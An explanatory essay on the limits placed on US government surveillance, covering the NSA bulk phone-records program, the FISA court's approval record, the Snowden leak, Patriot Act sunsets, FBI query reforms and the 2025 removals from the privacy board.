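The American program that collected nearly everyone's phone records was a test of secret courts, public exposure and expiry dates as limits on the operator. A secret surveillance court approved the program in 2006 on condition that analysts search the records only for numbers they had good reason to suspect. In 2009 the court learned that the National Security Agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. A judge on the court wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

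The court could learn of the violation only after the government reported it. From 1979 to 2012, the court turned down only 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications, although officials often revised or withdrew weak ones before a ruling. Most Americans learned of the phone program only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In January 2014, an independent privacy board reported finding no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

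An expiry date then helped end the program. The law behind it was due to lapse in June 2015, so opponents could block its renewal without needing a majority to repeal it. Congress replaced the program with a narrower system in which phone companies kept the records. The agency gave up that system in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

Expiry dates had done much less before the leak. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It also extended the power behind the phone program several times while most of the public didn't know how the government was using it. Even regular votes may not end a power quickly. If Congress votes on a power every five years and each vote has a 90 percent chance of renewing it, the power has a 66 percent chance of still being in force after four votes.

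Oversight has also changed behavior without ending a program. The FBI can search for Americans in the communications that the government collects by targeting foreigners abroad. Court opinions revealed improper searches, including some for protesters and political donors. After the FBI tightened its rules and changed its software, its searches for Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. A single cyberattack investigation accounted for more than half of the earlier total, so the reforms did not cause all of the fall.

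Governments can also weaken an overseer without repealing the law that created it. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the privacy board that had examined the phone program. That left one member, too few for the board to issue new reports in its own name.
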